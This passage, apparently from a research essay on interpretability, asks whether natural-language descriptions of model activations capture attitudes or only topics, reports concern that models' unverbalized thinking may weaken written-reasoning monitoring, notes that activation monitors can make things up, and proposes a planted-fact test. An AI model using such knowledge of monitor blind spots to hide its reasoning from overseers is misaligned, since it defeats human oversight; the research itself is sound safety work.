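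It is unclear whether such text reports attitudes or only topics. A description is a whole sentence, so it is closer to the log of thoughts that Chalmers would like than a list of active concepts is. The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present in *Circuits Updates* as an improved way to read out the concepts a layer represents, gives such a list. But even a description such as "the network is real" could refer to something the model believes, a possibility it is considering, or how the last web page looked. Training rewards a description for helping to rebuild the activation. If the attitude makes only a small difference to the activation, the describing model can leave it out, or guess it from the topic, and still do well.

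Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that reading what models write may become less useful for catching problems, because more of their thinking happens without being put into words. Lindsey says this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring tools that inspect activations directly. These tools are still hard to rely on. Anthropic warns in its incident report that natural language autoencoders can make things up, and it placed more trust in the models' written reasoning and answers to questions, because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

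Researchers could use models with planted facts to test directly whether the descriptions capture attitudes. One copy of a model could learn from training documents that a network is real, a second could be prompted to suppose that it is, and a third could want it to be real because that would make a task easier. The topic would be the same for all three. If people who saw only the descriptions could tell the copies apart and predict which one would refrain from a harmful action, the descriptions would capture more than the topic.
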